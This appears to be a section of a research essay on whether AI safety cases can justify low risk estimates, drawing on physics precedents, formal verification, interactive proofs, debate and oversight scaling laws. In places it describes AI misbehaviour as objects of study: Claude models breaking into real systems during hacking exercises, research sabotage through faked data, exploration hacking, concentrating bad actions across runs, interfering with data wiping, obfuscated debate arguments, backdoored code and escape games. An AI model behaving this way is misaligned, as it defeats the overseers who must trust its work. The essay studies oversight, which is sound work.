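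The developer has that information, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives this kind of evidence only modest weight. It calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely" based on four arguments combined. The argument from the specific training processes, taken alone, supports only "somewhat unlikely".

### Evidence from real use

Real use can quickly distinguish a safe system from a test-dependent one, because a test-dependent system then has no test to respond to. Suppose a test-dependent system does harm in 1% of real uses. After 1,000 closely monitored uses without harm, the probability that the system is test-dependent falls from 14% to less than one in 100,000, which no number of recognisable tests could achieve. But if the system is test-dependent, people should expect about ten harmful failures during those uses. This is acceptable when the harm is small and reversible,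 as it often is when a software company releases a new version to a few users first and fixes the failures they find.

People also have to notice the failures. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the July incident by detecting unusual data transfers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that searches of old records can miss cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises and found three in which Claude models had broken into real systems, but it missed a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about how often such break-ins happen, but most of these records came from training and tests, and in all four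 cases the developers had told the model that it was in a simulation.

A clean record in real use is also weak evidence that a system won't do harm when a rare opportunity arises. If the opportunity comes once in a million uses, a system that would take it is about as likely as a safe one to get through a thousand uses without harm, and its first failure may be the disaster itself. To learn more before then, assessors have to stage the opportunity, but the system may recognise that it is being tested.

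## Doubt about the safety argument itself

Every numerical estimate of risk rests on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. This applies both to a failure rate calculated from clean tests and to a probability inferred from readings inside a model. When the estimated risk is very small, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter far more than the estimate.

### The risk that the argument is wrong

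Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a reader should conclude from a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the report's argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if its argument is sound. The reader has to estimate the rest. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. The total is then about a thousand times the reported one in a billion, and calculating the reported figure more precisely would barely change it. Even if the reported risk were zero, the one in a million would remain. For ordinary risks, such as 10%,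 adding one in a million makes no practical difference.

A one-in-a-thousand chance that a safety argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, despite having strong reasons to be careful. These are loose comparisons, since many errors do not overturn a conclusion and a safety review gets more checking than a typical paper. But they make it hard to believe that an argument has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

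A safety argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay generates heat. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Cautious inputs do not protect against such errors, so an engineer who doubles every load in a model will still get the wrong answer if the model leaves out the wind.

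Some critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil looks equally dangerous and the risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the one in a billion at face value, the estimate is still

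0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

or a hundred times the report's figure.

The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so the dispute is about which values to put into it. The hardest quantity to estimate is P(*X* | not *A*), the risk if the argument fails, because people often give bad arguments for true conclusions. A bridge can be safe even if its engineer made a mistake in the calculations.

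### What 99% confidence permits

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work out what happens if an assessor makes no assumption at all about that quantity. Their assessor will say only, "I am 99% confident that the system fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands." Write *y* for the claimed failure probability and *x* for the doubt, here 1%. In the worst case consistent with the statement, the system fails exactly as often as the claim allows if the claim is true, and on every demand if it is false. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

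*y*(1 − *x*) + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy* = 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001 ≈ 1.01%.

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with P(*X* | not *A*) set to one. As with the emergency shutdown system, nearly all of the total probability comes from doubt about the argument. To be sure that the failure probability is below one in 1,000, the assessor would need to be 99.91% confident in the one-in-10,000 figure.

Bishop and colleagues call this bound too conservative to be useful by itself, but a short record of success lowers it sharply. For an assessor who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below one in 2,000, the worst-case failure probability is 1.05% before any evidence. It falls to 0.057% after 50 demands without a failure, because a system that fails nearly every time would not have got through them. More successes bring it closer to one in 2,000 but never below, unless the assessor also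 gives some probability to the system having no faults.

The improvement depends on the 50 demands representing real use, so an assessor can't count on it if they seriously suspect that an AI system behaves well only in tests.

Engineers can also respond to doubt by relying less on the doubtful claim. The computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B reactor was originally required to have a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system also protected the reactor. Regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later testing supported it with high confidence.

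### Setting fire to the air

Some hazards cannot be judged by counting demands, because no one would survive the first failure. Physicists have had to judge several of these. *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Edward Teller raised one at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. An atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere burned.

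In a 1946 report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, three Manhattan Project scientists summarised the case that a nuclear weapon would not ignite the atmosphere. They compared the rate at which fusion would release energy with the rate at which hot air would lose it as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the scientists assumed roughly the highest rate that the size of the nuclei allows. They made similarly pessimistic assumptions wherever else they were unsure, and the calculated losses still exceeded the energy released at every temperature.

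At the most extreme temperatures they considered, energy losses exceeded gains by a factor of less than three, though reaching those temperatures would have taken bombs far larger than any then planned. They called for more work because the argument was complex and good experimental data were lacking. Physicists have since found a much larger safety margin. Even if nitrogen were many times as reactive as the best fusion fuel known, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it.

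Bethe (2020), in an article written decades before its republication, made a second argument by comparing the material around an atomic bomb with the centres of ordinary stars, where the temperature is about 20 million degrees. The material around the bomb would be much cooler, so nuclear reactions in it would be rarer than in stars. This comparison does not depend on the energy calculation, so an error in one would probably not affect the other.

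### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15, according to the laboratory's *66 years ago*. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error to the lithium fuel, which added far more energy than the designers expected. Ord and colleagues use the test as their main example of a failed model. The designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of the isotope lithium-7.

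However, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in the official history *Castle Bravo*, found a radio message sent eleven days before the test, in which the designers gave an upper limit for the yield as well as a best estimate. They did not expect the yield to reach this limit but wanted safety planners to allow for it. The actual yield of 15 megatons was about twice the best estimate but within the upper limit. The commander of the scientific group had already based the distances for aircraft on an even larger figure, which may have saved lives.

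The test still harmed people, because a different argument failed. Planners used wind forecasts to map the sector where dangerous fallout might land, and required that it contain no inhabited islands. The high-altitude winds then differed from the forecast by about ten degrees. This was within the normal error, but it sent fallout over three inhabited atolls within hours and overexposed about 665 island residents to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened at the predicted yield too, since cloud size depends only weakly on yield. A 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud of similar height and width. Both men worked for institutions involved in nuclear weapons, but they base their account on messages and measurements from the time.

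The fallout is the more instructive failure for anyone assessing a safety case. The planners had a cautious bound on the quantity they worried about, but a much thinner margin on one that mattered more to people living nearby.

### Black holes and strange matter

Particle colliders prompted two further worries. A collision might create a clump of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter on contact, or a black hole that swallows the Earth. In both cases physicists relied on the evidence that cosmic rays have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any machine can produce, without destroying them.

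An influential 1999 analysis put an upper bound of two in a billion per year on the risk from strange matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step has one chance in 10,000 of a mistake, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is over a million times the bound. In 2005, five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. If colliders or cosmic rays often destroyed planets, anyone left to consider the question would live on a planet that happened to survive, so survival alone is weak evidence of safety. They repaired the argument using estimates of when planets form, and tightened the bound to one in a trillion per year.

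The arguments about black holes changed more often. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, lays out the sequence:

- In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at CERN near Geneva, might be able to.
- In 2003, a CERN group replied that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which no experiment had confirmed.
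- In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned whether this radiation exists.
- In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a new analysis that did not depend on evaporation.

The 2008 analysis has three layers. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it already. If they neither evaporate nor keep a charge, they either grow too slowly to matter or would have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see. The argument fails only if all three layers fail, so it is much stronger than any one of them.

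Ord and colleagues praised this structure but didn't think it was enough. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from running the LHC, the probability of destroying a world of 6.5 billion people must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for assuming a figure that low without a further argument. That demand is reasonable, but the cosmic-ray evidence arguably meets part of it, because it counts against disasters nobody has thought of as well as those on the list.

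Johnson worries more about the reviewers. All five members of the group that CERN set up in 2007 to assess the LHC's safety came from CERN's own theory division, and one of them later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". Experts in the same field also make simple mistakes. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnets burst in a test because its designers had overlooked an elementary balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had missed the error. Still, the argument based on white dwarfs relies on evidence the reviewers could not influence, and anyone with the training could check it.

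### What physics supplied

Physicists could bound the danger in the atmosphere and collider cases without knowing every detail. Nitrogen nuclei, for example, can't react more often than they collide. Physicists knew which quantities mattered from theories that engineers had tested in thousands of other settings. Comparable events had also occurred naturally on a vast scale, so some of the evidence didn't come from people with a stake in the outcome.

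Assessors of advanced AI currently have no theory of trained networks that gives an upper limit on how badly a system will behave in a new situation. They also have no natural population of superhuman AI systems that have run for a billion years, and the record of weaker systems is useful only to the extent that stronger ones resemble them.

The nearest equivalent to the physicists' upper limit is an inability argument, which is the argument that a system is too weak to cause the harm whatever it tries to do. This argument can be strong for a weak system, but it weakens as systems improve.

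### Seven claims at 99.3%

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate confidence in an argument of that type. They took a template safety case that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, and worked on the part about new kinds of attack. It claims that the developer would need at most seven days to detect such an attack and take the system offline. Three claims support this:

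- monitoring detects every novel attack within one day;
- the developer updates the safety case within five days of detection;
- the developer takes the system offline within one day once the safety case no longer holds.

Four more claims connect the evidence to these three and the three to the conclusion, which makes seven. Barrett and colleagues first tried some illustrative values, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims. Multiplying all seven probabilities gave an overall confidence of about 20%. They then asked how confident an assessor has to be in each claim to reach 95% overall. If all seven have the same probability *p*,

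*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 99.3%.

They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in claims about how people will respond to attacks nobody has seen. A full safety case also has many more claims. With 70 instead of seven, each would need about 99.93% confidence.

Multiplication is correct only if the claims are independent. Barrett and colleagues also add up the doubts: if seven claims each carry a doubt of 0.71%, the total doubt is 5%. They say this method assumes independence too, but it doesn't need to, because the chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. So 99.3% confidence in each claim is always enough for 95% overall, but it isn't always necessary. For example, the same staff and budget might support monitoring, updating and shutdown, so that all three work well or all three work badly. If the seven claims were either all true or all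 false, 95% confidence in each would be enough.

The calculation also treats every claim as essential, but the developer would still meet the seven-day limit if detection took two days and the update only three. An assessor's 95% confidence in the argument therefore doesn't imply a 5% chance of disaster. A developer who spells out a hidden assumption also lowers the calculated confidence by adding a claim, even though the case is now more transparent.

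Separate lines of argument raise confidence because only one of them has to be sound. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. The gain shrinks if they share a weakness. If 2 percentage points of each argument's 10% doubt come from a common assumption, such as the accuracy of the same test data, the chance that at least one is sound is about 97%. Adding more arguments that rely on that assumption can't raise it above 98%. The physicists' layers of argument were valuable because calculations about black holes and observations of stars are very unlikely to fail for the same reason. Three arguments from an AI developer give much less protection if they are all based on the same model's behaviour in the same tests.

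Searching for flaws is often better than estimating how many there are. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers make the strongest safety argument they can while other people, including outsiders, try to find flaws in it. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Ord and colleagues made a similar proposal for physics, in which one team estimates the risk and another tries to demonstrate it. CERN's panel of five reviewers included nobody trying to demonstrate the risk.

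### Computing a bound from a model of the world

Some researchers want to replace informal safety arguments with mathematical ones. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods with three components:

- **A world model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
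- **A verifier:** a procedure that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a system that balances an electricity grid, the world model would describe power stations, lines and demand, and the specification would limit voltages and blackouts. The certificate can state a probability, such as "the chance of an unacceptable effect is below one in a million". Testing can't supply such a bound for rare disasters. The certificate also covers situations that no tester has tried, so a system gains nothing by recognising tests.

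But the bound is a value of P(*X* | *A*). Suppose there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, and that the system then has a 10% chance of causing the disaster. The total risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

or a thousand times the certified figure. Better provers, whether human or machine, make certificates easier to produce but don't change this sum.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that adequate world models are possible for the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, so proving that a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require a model of the human body far more detailed than biology can offer, along with data about the state of the world that nobody could collect. The objection is strong for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, since its most important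 effects depend on how human minds respond to it, but weaker for a grid controller, because engineers already model grids and check their models every day.

Defenders have two good replies. A world model doesn't have to be accurate if it overestimates the danger, as the 1946 calculation did. But it is hard to know which errors do that, and the Castle Bravo planners were careful about the yield but not careful enough about the wind. Operators can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller when they differ. This works if the operators notice the difference before it does serious harm.

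*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that accounts for doubt about the model. It keeps many candidate theories of the world, weights them by how well they fit the data, and blocks an action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts harm. This is better than trusting one model, but the guarantees still assume that the true theory is among the candidates. That assumption can fail, as it did when Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactivity.

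In 2024, the British research agency ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach for settings such as energy networks. Nobody has produced a certified bound on catastrophic risk for a general-purpose frontier model. The approach looks most promising where engineers can restrict a system to a setting they know how to model.

### Whether anyone can justify the numbers

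The calculations in this section need probabilities that an argument is flawed, that a model is missing something, and that disaster follows if the argument fails. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that no one has a sound basis for one well-known set of such probabilities, forecasts of human extinction from AI. They consider three ways to justify a forecast. There are no similar past cases to count, and there is no theory from which to derive the probability, as astronomers can for an asteroid on a known path. The third way is subjective judgement, and they see no reason for governments to treat one person's intuition as a measurement.

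The forecasts vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with excellent records on other questions. Those records don't show which group is right, because the forecasters earned them on questions that are resolved often. Waiting doesn't help much either. If one person puts the chance of extinction within a century at 1% and another at 0.01%, a century of survival favours the second estimate by a factor of only 0.9999 / 0.99, or about 1.01.

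*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to use rough, disputed probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice with consequences. This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore a warning until it comes with a measured probability. But it doesn't show that any particular estimate is right, and the *Challenger* engineers at least understood the part they were worried about.

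Narayanan and Kapoor aim their argument at alarming forecasts, but it applies equally to reassuring ones. If the available methods can't justify a 10% estimate of the chance of extinction, they can't justify an estimate below one in a million either. A phrase such as "very unlikely" in a developer's risk report needs the same support as a number. The practical effect of the objection depends on who bears the burden of proof. The lack of justified estimates favours the developer if a regulator has to show that a system is dangerous, but it is a reason to refuse permission if the developer has to make a safety case.

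The objection also doesn't apply to every number. A failure rate based on 3,000 representative trials has a sound statistical basis, and so does an estimate of how often a monitoring tool misses faults that researchers have planted. Ord and colleagues suggest using common, smaller accidents to check a model of rare, large ones, which would give some forecasts a track record. But there is no such basis for using these figures to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, in a system unlike any that people have tested. Physicists assessing the risk from black holes could make that kind of inference because they had evidence from white dwarfs.

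## Judging a system more capable than its assessors

Somebody has to judge every safety argument. If the system is superhuman, the judge is by definition less capable than the system at the tasks that matter for judging it. One impossibility argument starts from this mismatch:

1. People are justified in their confidence that a system is safe only if they can judge the evidence for it.
2. The behaviour of a superhuman system, and the reasons behind it, are beyond what human assessors can judge.
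3. So human assessors are never justified in their confidence that a superhuman system is safe.

This argument is already about confidence, so lowering the standard from "proved safe" to "shown to have a low risk" doesn't weaken it. It would also distinguish superhuman AI from bridges, which can't outthink their inspectors.

The first premise is reasonable if it allows assessors to have help. Few airline passengers could judge a certification file, but they have good grounds to trust the people who did. An assessor may likewise rely on an instrument, a colleague or another AI system if there is some reason to think it reliable.

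People who can't do something may still be able to judge it, so the second premise is too hasty. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. Finding the factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an afternoon. The person checking doesn't need to know how Cole found them or be nearly as good at mathematics.

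Safety is harder to check than a multiplication because it concerns everything a system will do, rather than one finished result. Still, computer scientists have shown that a weak checker can sometimes judge claims even when nobody can write down a short answer like Cole's.

### A weak checker and an all-powerful prover

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be dishonest. A standard example uses graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other.

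Suppose the prover claims that two graphs, A and B, are *not* isomorphic. With 100 points there are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible relabellings, so the checker can't try them all. Instead, the two repeat the following steps:

1. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose A or B.
2. The checker shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers whether it came from A or B.

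If the claim is true, the shuffled graph matches only one of the originals, and an all-powerful prover always answers correctly. If the claim is false, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either. It then contains no trace of the coin flip, so even unlimited intelligence can only guess, and the checker catches the false claim with probability one half in each round. The chance that a false claim survives 20 rounds is

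(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million.

This bound is usable, and it holds against every possible prover. An assessor who is 99% sure that the claim is false, and then sees 20 correct answers, should end up about 99.99% sure that it is true. The assessor never becomes certain, but each extra round halves the remaining chance of error. The prover knows that it is being tested, but this doesn't help it, whereas a test-dependent AI system can use the same knowledge to pass every test.

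By 1990 researchers had shown that interactive proofs work for every problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out which player can force a win in certain board games on boards of any size.

The graph protocol depends on keeping the coin secret, since a prover that could see it would get every answer right. More importantly, these protocols all need a claim with an exact mathematical meaning, such as "these graphs are not isomorphic", and "this AI system is safe" is not such a claim.

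### Proofs that few people can follow

Mathematicians now routinely use a simple checker on work by a much stronger prover. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a finished proof only if every step follows from Lean's axioms and rules. The check is the same whether a student, a professor or an AI system wrote the proof.

In November 2026, a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, came via Anthropic's Claude (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). An assessor can be confident in the result without following the proof or trusting Claude, but has to trust Lean's kernel, the short program that checks the proof. The kernel could contain a bug, but people can study it for years and compare it with independently written checkers. This doesn't give a numerical probability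 of error, such as one in a million, but the remaining doubt is about a small, fixed piece of software rather than a very long argument.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero. This is harmless to people who know the convention, but a careless author could end up proving something quite different from the textbook theorem. So someone has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement takes only a few lines, and mathematicians agree on what it should mean.

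No such statement exists for "safe". A superhuman system might prove that its successor meets a specification of ten thousand lines, but human assessors would still have to judge whether the specification fits what people want and whether its assumptions about the world are true. Rushby holds that formal proof can settle neither question. A stronger prover could make the problem worse, because it can search more thoroughly for designs that satisfy the specification, including ones that exploit a loophole in it.

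The second premise is therefore false as a general statement, because people can justifiably trust some results they could never have produced or even understood. But it may still hold for the open-ended questions a safety case has to answer, such as whether a system's research results are honest.

### Debate

Scalable oversight is the search for protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several, including systems that criticise their own work and games between a prover and a verifier. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, has the most developed theory of these protocols. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. Honesty is meant to be the winning strategy, because a capable opponent should expose any lie.

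A dispute over a long calculation shows how a judge can settle a question too big to check directly. One system claims that a million-step calculation gives 7, and its opponent disagrees. The first system states its intermediate result after half a million steps. The opponent points to the half that contains the mistake, and they repeat the procedure on that half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it by hand.

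*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) summarises what debate can achieve in theory. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and can cross-examine each other, a judge with modest computing power can get the right answer to any question in a class called NEXP. This class includes questions whose shortest proofs are exponentially long, too long for the judge to read. Real debaters have limited computing power, and whether debate works for them remains unclear.

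The main theoretical obstacle is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller ones so that only one is false and neither side can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers as an example. Suppose a huge number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so the honest opponent knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false, but finding out which one could take longer than the age of the universe.

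If the opponent has to name the false claim, a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The judge can't solve this by siding with anyone who says "there is a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest debater could say that about any sound argument.

In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims, but the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of picking out the false one. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%, which implies one false claim among them on average. The prover can win only by showing that particular probabilities are wrong, and it can't do that because it can't locate the false claim either. An argument whose mistake is hidden from both sides therefore no longer wins the debate.

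The repair assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the final answer. Many arguments are not stable. If a conclusion requires 1,000 independent claims to be true, lowering each claim's probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. The protocol gives no answer to unstable questions, which is safe but useless. It also doesn't penalize a prover for using the same word in different senses in different claims, which cross-examination can expose.

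The theorems also don't cover how well human judges perform. Buhl and colleagues report some experiments in which debate made judges more accurate, but the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as a text that only they could read. So far the benefit hasn't carried over to cases where everyone has the same information. This is worrying because a superhuman system's main advantage would be better reasoning, not access to a hidden text. Judges may also find a false argument more persuasive than a true one, and training would then reward persuasion.

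### A safety case built on debate

Most of the work by Buhl and colleagues, written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, sketches the safety case a developer could make if debate worked. The case concerns a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Buhl and colleagues focus on the danger of sabotage, such as the agent faking data to lead the company to false conclusions.

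The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, for example 12 hours, in which it does what would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back a research paper, and the data centre is then wiped. A version of the model trained as a checker holds several debates about whether the paper is true, and the company uses the paper only if it passes all of them. The safety case makes four main claims:

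1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of at most ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

If all four hold, the assessors have a risk bound without having to check the agent's research unaided. The last claim rests partly on counting bad actions. Suppose sabotage requires ten bad actions, the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, and on average one action in 1,000 is bad. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a scheming agent could take ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others, which gives the same average but a one in ten chance of sabotage in any given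 run.

Assessors therefore need evidence that the agent can't concentrate its errors, as well as an average error rate. Wiping the data centre helps by stopping one run from passing messages to the next. Buhl and colleagues admit that the agent might interfere with the wiping, and that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

They also give a formula for the total harm. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, *k* the delay before retraining and *T* the total number of decisions. Compared with a fully aligned system, the agent then loses at most an amount of the order of

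ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*.

The first term covers harm from changes in behaviour that training has not yet corrected. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its average per decision falls towards zero. The second term covers mistakes that the judges don't catch, and its average stays at ρε′ however long training continues. Both terms are small only if ρ is small. The formula gives no reassurance if one decision could cause a catastrophe, so the sketch covers only low-stakes settings, where serious harm takes many bad actions. Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not qualify.

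Even in a low-stakes setting, the case depends on claims that nobody can yet show to be true, including that the agent tried to win during training. An agent might avoid certain good strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. It might never use a counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Developers currently have no robust method for getting evidence that an agent isn't doing this.

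Another assumption is that human judges make no large systematic errors. Random errors average out over training, but a bias that most judges share does not. Developers could measure human accuracy in fields such as mathematics, where they know the right answers, but accuracy may be lower in fields where they don't.

The sketch also assumes that a debate covering every possible argument and counterargument would reach the truth. Experienced researchers often know that a project will fail but cannot defend this judgement step by step. Debate may therefore miss the kind of judgement that safety research needs.

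Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Nobody can put a number on ε for a real system, so the sketch gives the form of a risk bound but no value. These gaps in a 2025 sketch don't support the "never" in the impossibility argument, because researchers may still fill them.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a different criticism of safety cases for AI alignment. It argues that they mostly try to justify a system once developers have finished it, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most, because it begins with how to train the system and continues the checks during use.

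### How oversight changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight.

They measured ability in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. If one player's rating is *d* points below the other's, its chance of winning is

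1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

This gives a player a 50% chance of winning against an equal, 9% against an opponent rated 400 points higher and 1% against one rated 800 points higher. Each model had a general rating, from a public chatbot leaderboard, and separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. The researchers fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general rating, then used them to estimate the Guards' chances against a Houdini with a general rating 400 points higher.

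| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that the Houdini put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time.

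The estimates already allow for the best use of a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The regress of overseers shows only that the last one remains uncertified, but here it is possible to calculate how much a chain helps. Suppose a game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and the system to be overseen is 800 points stronger. The Guard's chances are then as follows:

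| Steps in the chain | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, so past some length, adding steps lowers the chance of success. In this example, the best chain more than triples the chance of success but still fails two times in three. Engels and colleagues find that a single step appears to be best when the game favours the Houdini at equal ability.

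These results show a trend but do not establish a bound. The percentages are extrapolated from fitted lines, sometimes well beyond the observed data. In Backdoor Code, for instance, even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than half their games against the weakest Guards, yet at a 400-point gap the Guard is estimated to lose 90% of games. Stronger models also won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding the working ones. The models deceived because their prompts told them to, and an AI that plays out an escape well in a story may not be able to carry out a real one. The calculation also treats the steps of a chain as independent, although a mistake at one step could easily cause another at the next.

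The lines for Debate, Mafia and Wargames are encouraging in one respect, because Guards gained more from extra general ability than Houdinis did. If that continues, a gap of a given size will become less dangerous as both sides improve. Backdoor Code showed the opposite, with the Guards' skill barely rising while the Houdinis' rose steeply. The danger therefore depends on the form of oversight as well as the size of the gap, and developers can look for forms that favour the overseer.

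Human assessors can also become more capable by using AI tools. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automating the research could widen or narrow this gap, depending on how it changes the need for oversight and people's capacity to provide it. Even a company with enough capacity might skip some oversight to save time or money.

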